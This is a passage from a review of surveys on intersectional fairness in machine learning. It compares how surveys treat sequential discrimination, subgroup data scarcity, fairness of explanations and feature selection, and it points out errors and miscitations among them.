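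- In *sequential* discrimination, a person meets several incidents over time. An older disabled woman might lose points for her sex when an employer reads her CV, for her disability in a test and for her age at the interview.

Kanubala and Valera use "multiple" to mean "additive", which is close to what Roy and colleagues call "cumulative".

In law, "intersectional" describes how a disadvantage arises, while in machine learning it usually describes which groups an analyst compares. A lawyer using this typology could call the additive lender's disadvantage cumulative rather than intersectional, but most measures that Roy and colleagues list as intersectional would still detect it.

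They found no earlier work on sequential discrimination with several attributes, so they suggest extending an existing formula. For one attribute, such as sex, the score at stage T is

F(T) = P(pass stage T | man) / P(pass stage T | woman) − Π 1/(1 + F(t)),

where the product covers all earlier stages. In their hiring example, 80 percent of men and 50 percent of women pass the first stage, so F is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6. Equal pass rates at the second stage give 1 − 1/1.6, or about 0.37. To score zero at the third stage, the employer would have to pass women about 2.2 times as often as men, which Roy and colleagues round to 2.

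This overcorrects. A ratio of 1.6 at the third stage would already give men and women the same chance of getting the job, while 2.2 would make women nearly 1.4 times as likely as men to get it. The formula penalises the second stage for not making up for the first, and then requires the third stage to make up for both.

Roy and colleagues also show how quickly data become scarce as attributes are combined. They divide the roughly 45,000 people in the Adult data by race, sex and age, with two values for each. The largest subgroup, older white men, has 22,856 people, of whom about 8,600 have high incomes. Only nine of the 555 young Black women have high incomes, so a test of equal opportunity for them would use just those nine people.

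They advise aiming for fairness across subgroups where there is enough data, because this also ensures fairness for each attribute. They say this holds "by any measure", but the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues is an exception. When data are scarce, they consider separate constraints for each attribute a useful fallback.

### Reviews that count papers

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers and analysed 30, checking each for six themes from the sociology of intersectionality. Of these 30, 97 percent touched on complexity, which includes having many groups, but only 53 percent discussed power. Among papers that cited work on intersectionality, 64 percent discussed power, compared with 25 percent of those that did not, although the second group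 had only eight papers. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that most researchers reduce intersectionality to fairness measures for subgroups.

*A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (Turcios, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) also finds that machine learning papers depart from intersectionality's origins in Black feminist thought. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) collects six such criticisms. One is that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because being refused a loan may be an inconvenience for one applicant and a disaster for another.

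*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews 189 papers from ten years of research on language models and other AI tools. It finds that the papers define bias narrowly, often in terms of gender.

The largest count comes from a medical review, *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which searched five databases, found 11,133 papers and included 467. Of the included papers, 261 studied race or ethnicity, 241 sex or gender, and 141 age. These figures add up to 643, so at least 88 papers must have studied two or more of the three attributes. The totals do not show whether those papers combined the attributes or analysed them one at a time. The review also lists 241 public datasets, only 15 of which appeared in five or more papers.

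*Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* (Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth, 2026) reviews 22 studies selected from 497 records. Seven of the 22 considered two or more kinds of disadvantage. The review excluded purely technical papers, so this proportion is weak evidence about research on algorithms.

Dinh, St Louis and colleagues (2026) are reviewing research on intersectionality in medical AI and published their protocol, *Intersectionality in AI and Machine Learning for Health Care*, in September. They searched medical and psychological databases in January and found 4,191 records. Their criteria exclude conference abstracts. The review will probably miss many methods papers, because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences that those databases cover poorly.

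### Explanations for subgroups

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey by Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard, covers more than 300 publications on whether explanations of a model's decisions are fair. A common kind of explanation gives each feature a score for its influence on a prediction. Popoola and Sheppard warn that these scores may describe the model equally well for Black people and for women, but less well for Black women. They found few systematic methods for checking this.

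One method, their own, changes a person's data slightly and measures how much the explanation changes, then compares the average stability across subgroups. Because small subgroups give noisy averages, it moves each average towards the mean for people with the same outcome. A subgroup's own data get a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the number of people and λ is a setting. If λ is 50, a subgroup of 500 keeps 91 percent of its difference from the mean, and a subgroup of 10 keeps 17 percent. As with structured regression, this adjustment could hide a real problem in a small subgroup.

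In tests on three datasets, models trained with this measure had more equal explanation stability than models from three other fairness methods. This is weak evidence because the training optimised the same measure used in the comparison.

### How the surveys compare

| Survey | Subject | Papers | Grouping | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gohar and Cheng | Fairness measures and training methods | No stated search | Six families of measures, and methods with or without sensitive attributes | Many methods fail to protect small subgroups |
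| Roy and colleagues | EU law and machine learning | No stated search | Cumulative, intersectional and sequential discrimination | Machine learning has neglected sequential discrimination |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Uses of intersectionality in AI fairness | 30 of 75 | Six themes from sociology | Most papers consider only subgroup measures |
| *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* | Bias in language models and other AI tools | 189 | Kinds of bias | Definitions of bias are narrow |
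| Liu and colleagues | Medical AI | 467 of 11,133 | Medical field, data, attribute and method | Research covers few attributes and mostly compares model performance |
| *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* | Explanations of decisions | Over 300 | Seven topics | Fair predictions can have unfair explanations |
| Norz and colleagues | Medical AI and patients | 22 of 497 | Social, algorithmic, structural and design bias | Few studies consider combined disadvantages |

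The surveys of methods agree that fairness for each attribute separately does not ensure fairness for subgroups that combine attributes, and that small subgroups lack data. The surveys rely on many of the same papers, especially those by Kearns and colleagues and by Foulds and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The surveys' classifications conflict in several places. Gohar and Cheng classify the ratio of the worst-off subgroup's result to the best-off subgroup's as a measure of max-min fairness. They connect this family of measures with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Roy and colleagues list the same ratio as a comparison between subgroups, which fits better. A model that is right for 60 percent of every subgroup gets a perfect ratio of 1, while a model that is right for 70 percent of one subgroup and 90 percent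 of another gets 0.78. Rawls's principle would favour the second model because its worst-off subgroup does better.

Mirsch and colleagues divide the measures into "a priori" ones, which match predictions to the training data, and "a posteriori" ones, which equalise results afterwards. They credit this division to Gohar and Cheng, whose survey does not contain it. Gohar and Cheng use "a priori" only to say whether the subgroups are defined in advance. By that standard, multicalibration belongs with the measure of Kearns and colleagues, but Mirsch and colleagues separate them.

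Popoola and Sheppard also say that Gohar and Cheng name unfair explanations as a critical open problem, but none of the seven problems concerns explanations. The survey's formula for the measure of Kearns and colleagues omits the weighting by group size. In the earlier example of a lender that rejects all 100 Black women among 1,000 applicants, the original measure gives a violation of 0.05 for these women, and the survey's version gives about 0.56. It is safer to take a measure's formula from the original paper.

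### What the surveys say about feature selection

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues suggest that the features difFOCI dropped only under joint conditioning could be a direction for research on intersectional fairness, and they cite Gohar and Cheng's survey. The survey does not discuss feature selection, so the citation shows only that the wider field exists.

The closest match is a passage about a tool that looks for bias in the numerical representations of words. The tool links a word to Black women only if the word is strongly associated with both Black people and women. Gohar and Cheng note that it can miss "hair weaves", a phrase associated with Black women but not with either larger group. Proxies that can be found only by testing attributes together pose a similar problem, but Gohar and Cheng do not extend the point to choosing a model's inputs.

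The gap may exist partly because most intersectional methods act during or after training, as Gohar and Cheng observe. Engineers usually select features before training, and only five of the 30 papers that Ovalle and colleagues reviewed applied intersectionality to the data at that stage.

Roy and colleagues do not discuss feature selection either. They mention research showing that the way engineers encode categorical attributes can bias a model, which is relevant to the doubts about how the census experiment encoded race. Popoola and Sheppard give one example of feature selection, in which researchers excluded features that were not morally acceptable, however well they predicted the outcome, but do not discuss how the selection might change with several sensitive attributes.

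Liu and colleagues also report that only 62 of the 467 papers they reviewed (13 percent) state whether the sensitive attributes were among the model's inputs. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much accuracy a model would lose from dropping a feature that overlaps with race and sex. Dinh and colleagues set out to record the stage of development at which each study applies intersectionality, which could show whether anyone in medicine uses it to choose features.
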